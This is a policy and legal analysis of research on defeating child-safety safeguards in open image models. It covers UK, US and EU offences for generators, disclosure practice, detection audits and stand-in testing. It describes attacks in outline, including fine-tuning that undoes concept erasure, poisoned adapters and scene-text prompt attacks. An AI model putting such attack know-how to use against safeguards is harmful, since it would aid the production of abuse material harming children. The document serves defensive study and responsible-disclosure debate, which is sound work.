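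The "No Blue Sky" principle applies only partly here. Research on attacks that offenders already use has a clear protective purpose, and publishing it gives them little new information. Under the principle, research on an ingenious attack that no offender was likely to invent deserves more suspicion. But developers of a new safeguard need to know about such attacks before they release the weights, so there is a strong case for researching them but only a weak one for publishing the research in full.

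## What may a researcher lawfully make, keep and publish?

American policy on dangerous pathogens controls which experiments get public money and leaves publication mostly to journals. Research on abuse imagery also falls under criminal law, which applies to the experiment, the files the researcher keeps and anything they share. Most of this law concerns images. In April 2026 the UK adopted an offence that also covers the tools for making them. Once it takes effect, a researcher there could commit a crime without producing an image.

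### The British offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child abuse images, or for "facilitating" their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so weights, adapters and code can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create near-identical offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

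The government describes the offence more narrowly than section 72 does. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for making CSAM. But the word "optimise" does not appear in section 72, and the section plainly covers making a generator, which the factsheet's summary of the offence leaves out.

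The phrase "for use for" probably protects ordinary developers, because it refers to a thing's purpose, and nobody builds a general image model for the purpose of abuse. It protects a researcher less clearly. The section doesn't specify whose purpose counts, or whether abuse has to be the main purpose or only one of several. A team that removes a safeguard to prove it can be removed has a good motive, but the result is still a model adapted so that it can make the forbidden images.

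This is harder to dismiss because section 77 of the same Act, which deals with people who run websites for abusers, applies only to someone who acts "with the intention of facilitating" abuse, whereas section 72 has no such words. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament left them out on purpose, and a defence lawyer could answer that "for use for" already has the same effect. No court can settle the point until the offence is in force and someone is charged with it.

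Section 75 widens the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include guidance on making pseudo-photographs, the legal term for made-up images that look like photographs. The 2015 version covered any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, but left out guidance on making these images. Most AI-generated abuse images are pseudo-photographs, so the 2015 version probably did not cover the guides that circulated among offenders in 2023.

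### A finding, some code and a set of weights

Suppose a British team discovers that further training can undo the safeguard in an open image model. The team would be legally safe publishing only that finding and a success rate, because the statement isn't for making images and gives no guidance on how to make them. This holds even if offenders could learn from it which model is weak.

General-purpose code is harder to judge. Code that restores any erased subject, and that the team tested on art styles, has many lawful uses and would be difficult to describe as made for abuse. But "facilitating" is a broad word, and the same code would be easier to describe that way if it came with an example file aimed at sexual content or a claim that it defeats child-safety measures. The code's name, instructions and examples could matter more than the program itself, because a court would have little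 other evidence of what the code was for.

Altered weights carry the most legal risk. If the team removes a safeguard whose function is to prevent CSAM, it has adapted the model in a way that makes such images possible. On a strict reading, the offence is complete when the training run ends, even if the team never publishes the weights, and keeping the file is a further offence of possession. A team that undid only the erasure of an everyday object would have a much stronger case, because its model would be no more useful to an offender than before.

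A written description of the method is more likely to fall under section 75. The offence is possession, so it could apply to reviewers and readers who download a paper as well as to its authors. A paper is probably guidance about creating abuse images if it works through the abusive case step by step, but probably not if it only describes how erased art styles come back, although an offender might learn something from that description.

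### The defences

A person accused of the guidance offence has a defence if they can prove that they had "a legitimate reason" for possessing the item. This defence applies both to the Scottish offence, in section 76, and to the 2015 offence in the rest of the UK. An academic who studies safeguards should usually be able to prove such a reason, while an offender with the same paper should not.

Section 72 has no such defence. A person accused of possessing a generator has a defence if they prove that it arrived unrequested and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of possessing or supplying one also has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence helps a researcher who deliberately altered the model. The intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people who assist Ofcom with its online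 safety work have further defences.

That leaves the defence of acting "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime". It isn't limited to police officers, and it covers crime anywhere in the world. A researcher could reasonably argue that finding weak safeguards helps prevent abuse. That argument is strongest when the model stays on a locked machine while the team tests it and tells the developer, and much weaker when the weights are on a public website, where the people the researcher hoped to stop could download them. But the researcher would have to prove the defence, and it is unknown how far it protects academics.

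Even a successful defence covers only the model. Making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is a separate offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and its crime-prevention defence is stricter because the accused has to show that making the image was necessary. A legitimate reason can excuse possessing or sharing such images, but not making them. A team might therefore be entitled to alter a model but still commit an offence by running it to test the alteration.

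The team's employer could also be criminally liable. Under section 250, an organisation is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their apparent authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running at least a substantial part of the organisation, which could describe the head of a small AI safety company but probably not a university lecturer. If an organisation commits the generator offence, directors and managers who consented to it or connived at it are also guilty.

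A model host does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a CSAM generator and promptly removes it or disables access once it does know. A researcher who privately reports such a file therefore gives the host a strong legal reason to act. This should make it easier to get purpose-made adapters taken down, but not popular base models.

### Testing with a minister's permission

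The government accepted during the passage of the Crime and Policing Bill that the law was hindering safety work. The minister told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, developers cannot tell without such tests when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked.

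The solution, the technology testing defence, applies only once ministers have made regulations. Ministers can then authorise particular people under those regulations to carry out tests, and give them a defence to the relevant offences. The power in the original Bill covered only the investigation of CSAM generators. In November 2025 the government replaced it with one that also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, as Hanson (2025) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

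The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The factsheet refers to "relevant organisations". Neither mentions independent academics, who have produced most of the published attacks on concept removal. A university could presumably apply, but a minister would find it easier to approve a developer testing its own model than an outside team whose findings could embarrass the developer.

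Permission to test also does not imply permission to publish. According to the factsheet, the purpose of testing is to learn what a model can do in order to prevent future crime, and the minister promised peers "rigorous conditions". An authorised team would probably be allowed to report that a safeguard failed, but it is very unlikely that the conditions would let it post the altered weights.

No minister appears to have made the regulations or named a tester by early December 2026. Until that happens, nobody can rely on the defence.

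### What is in force

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, when it received Royal Assent, but law firms' summaries differ on when its provisions take effect. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a guide published in May, says the whole Act would take effect on 29 June. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a briefing published in July, says only certain provisions started that day.

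DWF is right, because section 255 does not list the offences on generators and guidance among the provisions that began automatically two months after Royal Assent. Those offences need a further decision by ministers in London, Edinburgh or Belfast to come into force.

| Section | Subject | Who decides when it starts | Status in the official text of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | CSAM generators, England and Wales | UK ministers | Not in force |
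| 73 | CSAM generators, Northern Ireland | Northern Ireland's Department of Justice | Not in force |
| 74 | CSAM generators, Scotland | Scottish Ministers | Not in force |
| 75 | Guidance, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | UK ministers | Not in force |
| 76 | Guidance, Scotland | Scottish Ministers | Not in force |
| 250 | Organisations' liability for senior managers | Started automatically | In force since 29 June |

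The August text already took account of the regulations made for 29 June, so the "not in force" entries are not just the result of a delay in updating the website. The entries may have changed since August. The contents page of 6 November refers to a later set of regulations bringing another part of the Act into force, and ministers can bring section 72 into force at short notice.

Until they do, the old position still applies. As the factsheet describes it, making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM is a crime, but models fine-tuned to produce it are not themselves illegal. This may not protect a researcher who keeps an altered model from an earlier project for long. Possession is a continuing state, so a file that was lawful when the team made it could become unlawful to keep on the day the section starts.

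### American law and the Anderegg ruling

AI-made images can fall under two parts of US federal law. The CSAM statutes cover images of real children, including innocent photographs altered to look sexual, and computer-made images that a viewer could not tell from real ones. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene depictions of minors, even if no such child exists.

The distinction comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment. In 1982 the court allowed states to ban the sale of CSAM, whether or not it was obscene, because making it harmed real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it struck down a ban on "virtual" CSAM because no real child is involved in making it. The government can still punish people for virtual images that are obscene. A work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct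 in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Another exception comes from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which held that the state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The Supreme Court refused in 1990 to extend this to images of real children. Once anyone could make obscene images of children who do not exist by typing a description, it became an urgent question whether the exception applied to those images.

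Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is accused of using an open image model to make hundreds of such images and of sending some to a minor. The government conceded that the charged images do not depict an actual child. The trial court dismissed the possession charge, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed on 25 August 2026. In the opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Judge John Lee wrote that the court had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but had to follow them. The government had argued that virtual images help abusers groom children and make it harder for police to identify real victims, but Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected such arguments in 2002.

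Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that a second judge agreed with the result but said courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) calls the ruling narrow by design and finds no real counterpart to its constitutional basis in the UK, where possessing such an image at home is a crime.

The ruling offers researchers very little protection. It binds courts in only three states, and it concerns possession at home, whereas most research happens in laboratories and on rented servers. The charges of producing and distributing the images still stand, so the ruling does not protect a researcher who makes a test image or sends one to a colleague. It also applies only if the images show no real child, and a researcher can't always be sure of that, because a model may reproduce a face from its training data.

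In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction under the same statute for receiving obscene anime images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children in it are real or fictional. That does not contradict the Anderegg ruling, since receiving an image is different from keeping one at home. In March, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the statute could cover a hand-drawn cartoon (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

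A researcher would be unwise to rely on the argument that a test image has serious scientific value and is therefore not obscene. A jury would judge the image by community standards while looking at it, and the argument is irrelevant to the CSAM statutes, which do not require obscenity.

None of these statutes bans tools as section 72 does, so an American team that publishes code or altered weights without making any illegal image is in a better position than a British team will be. It can also claim some constitutional protection for what it writes. However, federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress had ordinary image files in mind, but a prosecutor could try to apply the definition to weights that reliably reproduce a particular abuse image from their training data. It would be a stretch to apply it to a model that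 could merely generate something illegal if prompted.

### The case for a safe harbour

Federal law has no exemption for testing. The closest provision is a defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It might help a person who came across an image by accident, but not a team measuring how often a safeguard fails, because that takes many attempts and the team intends the result.

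Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should create a safe harbour, a rule protecting people from prosecution if they test models in good faith and follow set conditions. The argument is that the present law deters the wrong people. An offender is already breaking the law and has no reputation to protect, but a company's lawyers will tell its engineers not to run the one test that would directly show whether the model makes CSAM. Prosecutors would probably leave a careful tester alone, but few people would risk their career or prison without a firmer assurance.

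There are serious objections to a legal exemption for testing. People caught with abuse images already claim to have been doing research, and a vague exemption would make that claim more believable. Testing also creates new illegal images, which may be stolen or leaked and can harm a real child if they depict one. A company could run a few token tests under legal protection and then advertise its model as safe. And if testers can learn nearly as much without making the images, lawmakers would be giving up a clear rule for a small benefit.

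Conditions on testing can address some of these risks. If testers have to register before they start, nobody can invent a scientific purpose after being arrested. Requiring testers to delete outputs at once, keep logs that an outsider can inspect and avoid any likeness of a real child would reduce the other risks. Britain's testing defence is a strict version of this approach, since a minister approves each tester in advance. It deals well with false claims of research, but it lets the government decide who may examine a model. The lack of any named testers suggests that it is also slow. A safe harbour open to anyone who meets published conditions would be faster and easier for independent researchers to use, but also easier to abuse.

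The case for protecting tests is much stronger than the case for protecting releases. Testers can find out whether a safeguard works and publish only the result. A safe harbour that also covered publishing altered weights would mostly benefit people with no interest in testing.

Some states have moved ahead of Congress, including Arkansas, which exempts some testing from its own law on AI-generated abuse images. A test that is exempt under state law could still break federal law, so a cautious lawyer in Arkansas would give much the same advice as one in a state with no exemption.

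### The European Union

EU directives set minimum rules that each member state turns into its own criminal law. The current directive on child sexual abuse dates from 2011 and already covers realistic images of children who do not exist. Member states may decide not to punish someone who makes such images purely for private use, if no real child's image was used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. They may also allow a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A test that is lawful in one member state can therefore be a crime in another.

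The European Commission proposed a replacement, known as the recast directive, in February 2024. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2025 and wanted the new law to cover AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse offences. The word "primarily", which section 72 lacks, would make general-purpose code fairly safe. It would also protect altered weights if the team could show that they were primarily for research. Parliament then had to agree a text with the member states' governments, and the IWF was still urging the EU to act in October 2026. Once there is a final text, member states will need time to write it into national law.

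National law can apply to researchers even if it has no offence aimed at tools. A German legal study of January 2026 on the liability of AI providers concluded that when a user makes CSAM with a model, the people responsible for the model, including independent developers and researchers, may also be criminally liable. Their liability depends in part on the model's intended purpose and the measures its makers took against misuse. A team that publishes altered weights has removed a protective measure, so it would start from a weak position. The study applies an interpretation of the statutes to invented scenarios, and German courts may disagree with it.

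### Intimate images of adults

The law gives researchers much more freedom with sexual images of adults than of children, because the wrong in adult images is the lack of consent. A team can recruit an adult who agrees to appear in test images, or use an invented adult face. A child cannot give such consent, and in Britain a sexual image of a child is unlawful even if the child is invented.

English law is stricter than most about making fake intimate images. Creating one of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The offence does not require sharing the image, so a researcher who tests whether a model will make such images from photographs of celebrities can commit it without publishing anything.

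Britain has also created separate offences for tools that generate purported intimate images, usually called nudification apps. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on these offences. As the title indicates, they cover making and supplying, whereas section 72 also covers possession. Someone who only downloads such a tool to study it is probably at less risk than someone who downloads a CSAM generator, but someone who publishes an adapter for undressing people in photographs is unlikely to get much protection from describing it as research.

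American federal law concentrates on publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, with an exception for disclosures made in good faith for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose. The federal CSAM statutes have no such exception. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to punish people who make such fakes available to the public, and states have until June 2027 to comply.

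Publishing an attack may still be unwise even if it has been tested only on consenting adults, because an attack that restores a model's general ability to generate nudity may also make CSAM easier to produce. A British prosecutor using section 72 would ask what the released attack was for. The team's choice of test images would be helpful evidence but might not settle the question.

### Teams in several countries

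Research teams often have members in more than one country. A UK national or a body incorporated in the UK that adapts a model abroad commits the British offence if the same act would be a crime in England. A British student working in an American laboratory could therefore commit an offence by doing work that is lawful for the student's colleagues.

Publishing altered weights can create legal problems for readers too. An American team might lawfully post the weights on an American host, but a colleague in London who downloads them to check the results would possess them in England. If the team knows that British researchers are likely to use the file, a prosecutor might argue that the team supplied it in England too, although enforcing that against someone who never visits would be difficult. Publishing only the finding causes none of these difficulties, and describing the method causes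 few. A team that publishes altered weights has to satisfy the strictest law that applies to any of its members, and each person who downloads the file has to satisfy the strictest law that applies to them.

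## How can a safeguard's failure be shown without making abusive images?

If a researcher reports only that a safeguard failed, the developer may dismiss the finding as "theoretical", as Schneier says software companies did. The most direct proof would be an abusive image, but making one is a crime. Releasing code or altered weights would also help offenders. If others can check the claim another way, the researcher has one less reason to release the attack.

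*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists checking such reports without illegal images as an open problem. Some partial solutions exist, but each proves less than an abusive image would.

### An audit that makes no pictures

In April 2026, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, published a way to tell whether an adapter was made for producing CSAM in *Evaluation without Generation*. The auditor attaches the adapter to its model and feeds in random noise with no written description. As the model starts removing the noise, the auditor records the activity in some of its internal layers, but never turns the result into a picture.

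In its simplest form, the audit averages these recordings:

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ samples of noise, and $H^{(t)}$ is the model's internal activity at step $t$ of $T$. An adapter changes how the model responds even to pure noise, and adapters with similar purposes should change it in similar ways. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which averages indicate harmless, adult and abusive adapters.

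To find out what the audit detected, the team first trained about 2,000 adapters, half on harmless pictures and half on adult pornography. On two of the three models tested, the audit separated pornographic from harmless adapters but barely distinguished adapters trained on two different harmless datasets. This suggests it was detecting the content rather than a quirk of how the adapters were made.

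The main test used adapters from a public model host and 126 known CSAM adapters, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. Of the 126, 18 were for the smallest model (860 million parameters), 34 for the middle one and 74 for the largest (12 billion). The audit flagged all 126. It also wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless adapters on the two smaller models and about 4% on the largest. It flagged between 2% and 4% of adult adapters, but some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

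In the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe describes this as 100% accuracy. That figure is the share of abusive adapters caught and leaves out false alarms. It also comes from small samples. A method that misses 15% of abusive adapters would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, the true miss rate for the largest model could be as high as about 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in real use.

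False alarms would be a bigger problem for a model host. Suppose a host receives 100,000 new adapters in a month, and 100 of them are for abuse. A false alarm rate of 4% would produce about 4,000 wrong flags, so only about one flag in 41 would be right. Moderators would have to judge doubtful cases by the adapter's name, description, sample images and uploader's history, because they couldn't generate pictures to check.

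The audit covers only adapters trained directly on abusive material. It may miss an offender who combines several individually harmless files, and the team tested it against only one kind of disguise.

More importantly for disclosure, the audit detects altered models but doesn't measure how strong a safeguard is. It can help a host confirm a report that a particular file is abusive, but not a claim that a developer's new safeguard is easy to undo, because it doesn't show how much work the alteration took. The team hopes to extend the method to models that nobody has adapted yet, according to Zewe, but that is a harder problem.

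The audit will have flaws, and Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds one to report it to them privately and wait to publish until every user has the fix. Coordinated disclosure suits the audit much better than image generators because the organisations running the detector want it to work and can update it.

A second method doesn't run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, treat an adapter's change to one part of the model as roughly

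$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w\,a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the cue that sets the change off, $w$ is the direction in which it pushes the model's output, and $\gamma$ is its strength. Standard linear algebra recovers $w$ from $\Delta W$ whatever the strength is, and $w$ turns out to reveal what the adapter was trained on.

This team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used no abusive adapters. It trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and its detector told the three groups apart with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector gave no confident wrong answers on 627 adapters with unrelated subjects. But an adapter trained on children's faces differs from one trained on abuse. Such a detector might flag an adapter that a parent made from family photographs, and Africa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it would recognise the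 combination of children and sexual content.

### Testing on harmless stand-ins

Researchers can also test the safeguard itself on a harmless subject, as Cretu's team did with children wearing glasses. The team explains in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that it chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers think the person is a child.

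People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. From these ratings the team estimated $r$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and then $Q$, the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one success:

$$1-(1-r)^{Q}\ge 0.95.$$

With ordinary prompts, $Q$ was 12 for the filtered model trained on one dataset and 9 for the one trained on the other, so roughly a quarter of attempts succeeded. The filter did make the children in the pictures look more than seven years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures, an effect that $Q$ does not measure.

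The team used a second stand-in to imitate a perfect training data filter. It took a model trained before a certain cartoon creature was invented, so the creature couldn't have been in the training data. No prompt the team tried produced the creature. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew the creature wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Position* with a different pair of subjects. They trained models on separate pictures of blond people and people in glasses, and the models could then generate blond people in glasses, though none appeared in the training pictures. So the ability to combine subjects doesn't seem limited to one stand-in.

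A safeguard's failure on a stand-in is more informative than its success. If a safeguard can't keep a model from drawing a cartoon creature, its developer should have to explain why the same technique would work better on abusive content. If the safeguard holds, abusive images may still be easier to generate, or offenders may try harder than the researchers did. Cretu's team similarly argues that a low $Q$ is enough to show that a defence is inadequate, but a high $Q$ may not show that it is adequate, because offenders can be patient and share the cost of computing.

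The exact rate doesn't carry over in either case. Pictures of children in glasses nearly always show a face and usually show clothes, while abusive images are more varied and may show no face. Cretu's team can't legally check how much difference this makes.

A stand-in also has to suit the safeguard. If a developer has removed sexual content from a model, glasses can't be used to test that safeguard, because the model can still draw them. A team could use the developer's technique to remove a harmless subject and then try to bring it back, but this would test the technique, not the model the developer released. Testing with nude pictures of invented adults would be closer to testing the real safeguard, but it would also bring the team closer to an attack that offenders want.

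Using a harmless stand-in is a reason to trust the finding, but it does not justify releasing the code, which may work just as well on other subjects. A sceptical developer could instead remove a harmless subject of its choice from the model and ask the researchers to bring it back. If they returned pictures of that subject, the developer would know that the removal technique had failed, and the researchers would not have had to share the attack.

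### Testers who may go further

Somebody with legal authority could test directly whether a model can generate CSAM. Kale and colleagues, who mostly describe the United States, report that hotlines can legally hold CSAM and train detectors on it, but only law enforcement can legally generate it, and police may lack the money or expertise to test models. Developers say they either use stand-ins or avoid such tests. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run secure, limited tests.

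Britain's testing defence would allow this once it takes effect. The IWF, which welcomed the plan in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules*, would be a good candidate because its analysts already handle illegal images and it doesn't sell models.

An authorised tester could receive an attack from a researcher in confidence, try it on abusive content, and announce only whether it worked. The tester could also run the same attacks on both abusive content and several stand-ins, then publish how closely the results agreed. A few such comparisons would make later stand-in studies easier to interpret, including those by teams without permission to test on abusive content.

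The choice of tester matters a lot, because a firm hired by the developer, like the one that tested Black Forest Labs' models, is not well placed to confirm an outsider's embarrassing claim.

Most companies will have to use only lawful tests for now. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, gives guidance on red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail, in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). It recommends using legal content and scenarios, chosen with help from lawyers and child-safety specialists, and testing again when the model or the product around it changes.

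Even a lawful test can produce an illegal image by accident, so under the guidance companies should decide in advance how they will report one. The alliance has written a standard form for telling the hotline and the police that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which should keep them from opening a pointless investigation.

### Why success rates come out too high

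Most studies of attacks report a success rate, usually scored by software. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads to unsafe images, stresses that its "unsafe" rates come from automated classifiers. A classifier may react to a patch of skin or a shape even when no person would find the picture realistic, or when the picture doesn't show what the attacker asked for.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in more than 200 public image models in *Open Models, Open Risks*. They found that scoring pictures with a detector alone substantially overestimates the practical risk, because many flagged pictures didn't match the request or were garbled. They then used a stricter measure that counts a picture only if it has the right content and looks plausible. By that measure, many models that users had altered kept some of their safety, while some models that had looked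 harmless were high-risk.

An inflated success rate matters more when the safeguard is strong. Suppose a detector counts 60% of attempts as successes but only 20% are usable. By the formula for $Q$, an offender needs 14 attempts rather than 4, which hardly matters to someone whose computer makes a picture in seconds. If the detector's figure is 3% and the true one is 0.1%, the number of attempts rises from 99 to nearly 3,000, and somebody has to look through the results. This second safeguard might deter many casual users, but the published figure would make it look close to useless.

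Inflated rates can lead researchers to disclose too little or too much. They can make a new attack look more dangerous than it is, so that researchers withhold a description that defenders could have used. They can also make existing models seem already unprotected, so that publishing another attack appears to add no risk. The second mistake is probably more harmful, because it weakens the case for caution when a safeguard still gives some protection.

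They also make disputes harder to settle. If a paper reports 90% and the developer's staff can find only 30%, the developer has an excuse to dismiss the whole finding, and the researchers will feel pressure to defend themselves by releasing their code.

Raw counts are even worse because they leave out the number of attempts. Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts, a failure rate of 50%, is very different from 500 in 10 million, a rate of 0.005%. A company may also report more failures because it has tested more thoroughly, and if critics punish it for that, it has a reason to test less. The arithmetic is right, though Tech Coalition's members would like people to read their failure counts charitably. It also asks companies to publish, alongside the counts, what they tested, how they tested it, and what they changed, which critics would want too.

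Age-estimation software raises a similar difficulty. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) asked six leading models for pictures of adults and checked the results with such software. All six produced some people whom the software classed as underage. This indirect measure is clever because nobody has to ask for a child, but some of those people may be adults with young faces.

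A success rate is much easier to interpret if the paper also gives the number of attempts, the rate without the attack, and how often people agreed with the software on a sample of the pictures. Researchers can do that last check for stand-ins such as glasses or cartoon creatures, but they can't lawfully do it for abusive images. They have to assume that the software's error rate for abusive images is about the same as for the stand-in.

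## What have authors released so far, and who sets the rules?

A team that has used harmless pictures to show that a safeguard fails still has the code, the prompts and perhaps the altered weights. In practice, the team decides which of these to release, and the conference it submits to decides whether that choice is acceptable.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences that involve diffusion models, found that some authors release their code openly, some delay it, and some include a statement on responsible disclosure. The survey does not count how many follow each practice, and nobody appears to have done so for attacks on image safeguards specifically, so it is unclear which is most common. Full releases let other researchers check the results but cannot be undone.

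### Sharing code only with vetted people

*Customization under Fire* (2026) describes an attack in which someone copies an adapter shared for image generators, hides a malicious function in it and uploads it again. The team left the most effective settings out of the paper and will give its code only to verified researchers and the security teams of model hosts. Before publishing, it contacted two large model hosts twice with a summary and examples. Both acknowledged the findings, but neither described a plan to deal with them.

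An outsider could check much of this. The hosts have the messages, and their records should show whether the team kept its test uploads private and deleted them afterwards, as it reports. The vetting is harder to judge because the team doesn't explain how it verifies people or who decides in a doubtful case.

Other parts of the statement are unsupported. The team calls its approach "standard" for research on attacks, but the survey found no standard. There is also no evidence of how long the missing settings would delay a capable attacker, who could look for them by trial and error. The team also reasons that ordinary users were not affected because its uploads were private. That is true of the experiment, but publication could still affect users later.

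The team says it is withholding the code to keep it from attackers until defences are in place. That makes sense for this attack, because the person who downloads a poisoned adapter is the victim and wants protection, and a host can scan its files. But the team also plans to give the code to a conference's evaluation committee once the paper is accepted or somebody proposes a defence, and a proposed defence doesn't protect users until a host installs it.

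If an attack restores an open model's ability to generate abusive content, later defences will not protect the copies people have already downloaded. A promise to withhold the attack code "until defences exist" would therefore either last forever or end for a reason unrelated to defences.

### An attack on closed models

*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) studies a weakness in how image models handle written words inside a picture. The team reported it to OpenAI and Google on 24 August 2026 and had received no substantive reply from either by 15 September. The team released materials for replication and defence, but withheld harmful prompts and any that someone could reuse directly against a commercial service.

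Both companies run these models on their own servers, so they could block the prompts or change the model for every user. Once a company has dealt with the weakness, the prompts lose most of their value to an attacker, and the team would have little reason to keep withholding them. A trusted outsider could also test whether the prompts still work, to check the team's reason for withholding them.

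We don't know whether either company changed anything. The team used OpenAI's form for reporting content and the feedback button in Google's product, and such general channels may not reach the people who could act. This fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. The notice was also fairly short, as the paper came out in October, five to ten weeks after the report. Project Zero gives software makers 90 days. Reporting an attack to a company that can fix its model gives it the chance to do so, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

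### The argument that attackers already know

The 2026 survey also defends its own publication, arguing that the attacks it covers are already public and that a clear overview of them helps defenders more than adversaries, who would be "willing to read several dozen papers in any case".

Readers can check the claim that the work is public against the references. The claim about who benefits is unsupported and doubtful because it considers only the most diligent adversaries, and a good summary is most useful to someone who would not have read several dozen papers. The survey reduces the risk of helping less diligent adversaries by describing methods in outline and leaving out harmful prompts, outputs and code, so its case for publication seems reasonable overall.

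The argument that misusers already have the capability is much weaker for a paper that introduces an attack. Its authors can't point to earlier publication, so they have to show, not just state, that offenders can already get the same result another way. This can also be checked by finding out whether a comparable model without the safeguard is in circulation.

### When the paper is about a defence

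Papers on defences also contain material that someone could misuse, and authors handle it differently. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for image safeguards. It releases the written prompts, labelled by type of risk, but withholds the source images and any unsafe pictures the models made.

This is nearly the reverse of the choice in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, where the team withheld the prompts. Both choices can be sensible, because a plain request for a forbidden picture gives an offender nothing new, while a prompt designed to get past a filter is itself the attack. Wang and colleagues also discourage people from using their materials to make unsafe content. There is no harm in asking this, but it is impossible to enforce.

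Some authors see no risk to manage. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which proposes a concept removal method, answers "N/A" to a conference's question about safeguards for risky releases. It explains that the method is defensive, the datasets are already public, and the work creates no new risky content. *DSS* (2026), another paper on concept removal, provides its full source code but acknowledges that testing the method may produce unsafe images.

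Calling a project defensive doesn't show that its release is free of risk, because offenders can study a published defence and practise against it on their own computers. Publication is usually still worth the risk, since other researchers need access to the defence to test whether it works.

### Eighty papers on language models

The best count of disclosure practices comes from research on text. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language models and defences for them. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of software for human language.) They checked each paper for a discussion of ethics, a report of coordinated disclosure and working code.

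None of the 80 papers reported a coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. If the papers were a random sample, the true share reporting disclosure would be unlikely to exceed 4%. Some authors may have told a company without mentioning it in their paper, so the count covers only reported disclosures. Many attacked older public models or small models they had trained themselves, so they had few people or no one to notify.

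Lent and colleagues found that about 36% of the papers came without usable code. They included broken links and empty code pages in that figure, so it doesn't measure how often code was withheld out of caution. They argue that missing code is a failing because attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, while busy defenders may not. The other 64% published code, and none reported warning anyone first.

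Lent and colleagues advise authors to contact those affected 60 to 90 days before publication and to state in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, they recommend making a best effort to alert the developer or host, but they don't set a period. They say authors should release code when appropriate and explain why when they don't. If releasing the code would be wrong, authors should also consider whether to publish at all.

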